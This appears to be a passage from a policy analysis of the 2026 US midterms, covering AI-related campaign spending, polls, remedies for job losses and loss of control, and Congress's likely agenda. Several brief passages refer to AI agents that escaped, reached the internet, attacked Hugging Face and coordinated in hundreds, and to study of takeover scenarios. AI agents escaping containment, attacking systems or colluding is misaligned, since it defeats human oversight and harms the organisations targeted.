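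Concern about data centres may have crowded out concern about both job losses and loss of control over AI. Mills (2026) reports in the *Newsweek* article *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told the magazine that voters were not angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt that the world was moving faster and was "less and less in their control". Someone who felt this way could support a candidate who talked about layoffs or one who talked about rogue AI.

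It is unclear how much AI affected votes. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, though more cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. However, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a pre-election poll that let them give any answer. AI was a secondary concern for many voters but rarely the main one. The difference between the polls is another example of how much question format matters.

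### Who paid for the campaigns

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Those that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million, and those that opposed it spent $27.9 million. The regulation side included both people who fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic and "AI populists", who think the problem is who controls AI. Both camps gained from the same campaign against the industry.

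The populists' two groups together opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. The Public First network, which is mainly concerned with advanced AI, backed Democrats who won and Republicans who mostly lost. Gage warns that the Democratic wave makes it hard to isolate the effect of the money. Since the same network backed candidates from both parties, its results suggest that party mattered a great deal.

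AI ethics researchers and advocates, many of whom made the distraction argument in 2023, spent nothing on the elections. There is no sign that donors who fear extinction would otherwise have given to them, though they might say that those donors have taken over. The money on the other side came from investors and executives who wanted less regulation of any kind.

That split also complicates the claim that talk of loss of control serves AI companies. Anthropic gave $40 million to the non-profit behind Public First. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to the opposing network, as did each founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. People who expected to profit from fears about AI would have little reason to pay for a campaign against safety rules. Such rules might still give one company an advantage over its rivals if smaller developers found it harder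 to afford expensive tests. Anthropic's donation is consistent with seeking that advantage and with sincere concern.

### Remedies that serve one concern or both

Even if the two concerns compete for attention, the same law may help with both. Much depends on how legislators write it.

| Remedy | Effect on harm from cost-cutting | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety standards | Useful if they cover how well AI does the work it takes over | Useful |
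| Limits on where firms use AI | Protect some jobs | Reduce opportunities, but not during testing |
| Liability for damage | Makes careless automation more expensive | Useful, but weak for the largest disasters |
| Disclosure | Shows where AI replaces staff | Shows failures early |
| Wage insurance | Replaces part of lost pay | Almost none |
| Equal taxes on hiring and on AI | Remove one reason to dismiss staff | Little |
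| Containment of frontier training | Almost none | Useful |

Liability, for example, would protect some workers' jobs but not others. In the earlier example of so-so automation, a firm saved $3,000 a year by replacing a $30,000 worker with a $27,000 AI system. If the system's mistakes cost customers $4,000 a year and the law made the firm pay for them, the firm would do better to keep the worker. But if the system made no mistakes, liability would not protect her job, because she could not sue over losing it to a system that worked well.

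Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the possible disaster grows. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so its expected bill is only $10 million. It would lose money by spending $50 million to remove the danger, even though society would gain far more than that. Legislators would need to require insurance or approve the most dangerous work in advance.

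The two risks need different kinds of disclosure, though one law could require both. An incident report on an agent that reached the internet helps other laboratories close the same security gap. A report on which tasks a firm has automated helps economists measure the effect on jobs and helps workers bargain. A single limit on use can address both risks. A rule that a qualified engineer must approve changes to a power grid keeps an engineer employed and denies an AI system unsupervised access. Such a rule would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, since they escaped before anyone had put them to use.

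Some critics would argue that AI can cause a catastrophe only if people are reckless, greedy or careless, and that society already has reasons to curb those faults, so there is little need to study scenarios of AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the "Argument from Human Frailty" and reply that researchers may have to study such scenarios to learn which human faults are the most dangerous. The July incidents support both sides to some extent. The failure to act on an alarm was an ordinary mistake, but it took specialists to discover how hundreds of agents had worked together.

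### Where budgets and time force a choice

Wage insurance and the containment of frontier training would mostly draw on different budgets, because governments would normally pay for the insurance and AI companies for the containment. They are more likely to compete for skilled people, who are scarcer than money. An inspector who understands AI systems well enough to examine a frontier model could also examine the software that an employer uses to monitor or replace its staff, but could not do both at once. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how staffing changes have affected the federal centre that evaluates AI models.

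Hearings also take time. Morrison Foerster's *What a Democratic Congress Means for Oversight in 2027* (2026) describes incoming committee leaders dividing up the work and setting priorities for public hearings. They plan to investigate the cost of living, civil liberties, alleged corruption and national security, with AI and data centres featuring prominently. With so many subjects to cover, a hearing about AI agents might displace one about government contracts rather than one about layoffs.

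Job losses seem to have received less attention from investigators than from candidates. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) sorts the technology investigations that lawmakers have promised into ten subjects, including chips, surveillance and AI companies, but none is about employment. This is weak evidence of crowding out, since loss of control has no separate category either. Congress also investigates wrongdoing more readily than lawful business decisions, and would probably deal with layoffs through tax and benefit laws.

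The laws that observers expect are a more serious concern for anyone who puts workers first. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, predicts that Congress will pass a bill in early 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. He thinks strict liability for developers or a halt to new data centres may also be possible. He does not mention wage insurance or tax reform. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote an earlier safety bill, argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver limits on AI.

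Halting data centre construction would slow the growth in computing power, which could give office workers more time to adapt to AI and researchers more time to improve control of it. But builders would lose some of the jobs that the construction boom has created.

Senate votes could force lawmakers to choose between addressing AI safety and protecting workers. Most bills need 60 votes, so with 55 or 56 seats, Democrats would need four or five Republicans. Republican and Democratic lawmakers have similar average views on both AI safety and jobs, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which rated every member of Congress. But it is easier to agree that jobs matter than to agree on a new tax or benefit. If adding wage insurance to a safety bill would lose those Republican votes, the bill's sponsors would have to decide whether to leave it out.

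They may also have to bargain over preemption, a provision that stops states from passing their own laws on a subject. The industry's largest political network wants one federal law to override state laws. A federal law with broad preemption could set safety standards for frontier models while preventing states from regulating how employers use AI to hire, monitor or replace people. A law against loss of control would then leave workers with less protection. Hashim expects preemption in the next bill to be narrower than in the one Trahan co-wrote, which would leave states more freedom to protect workers.
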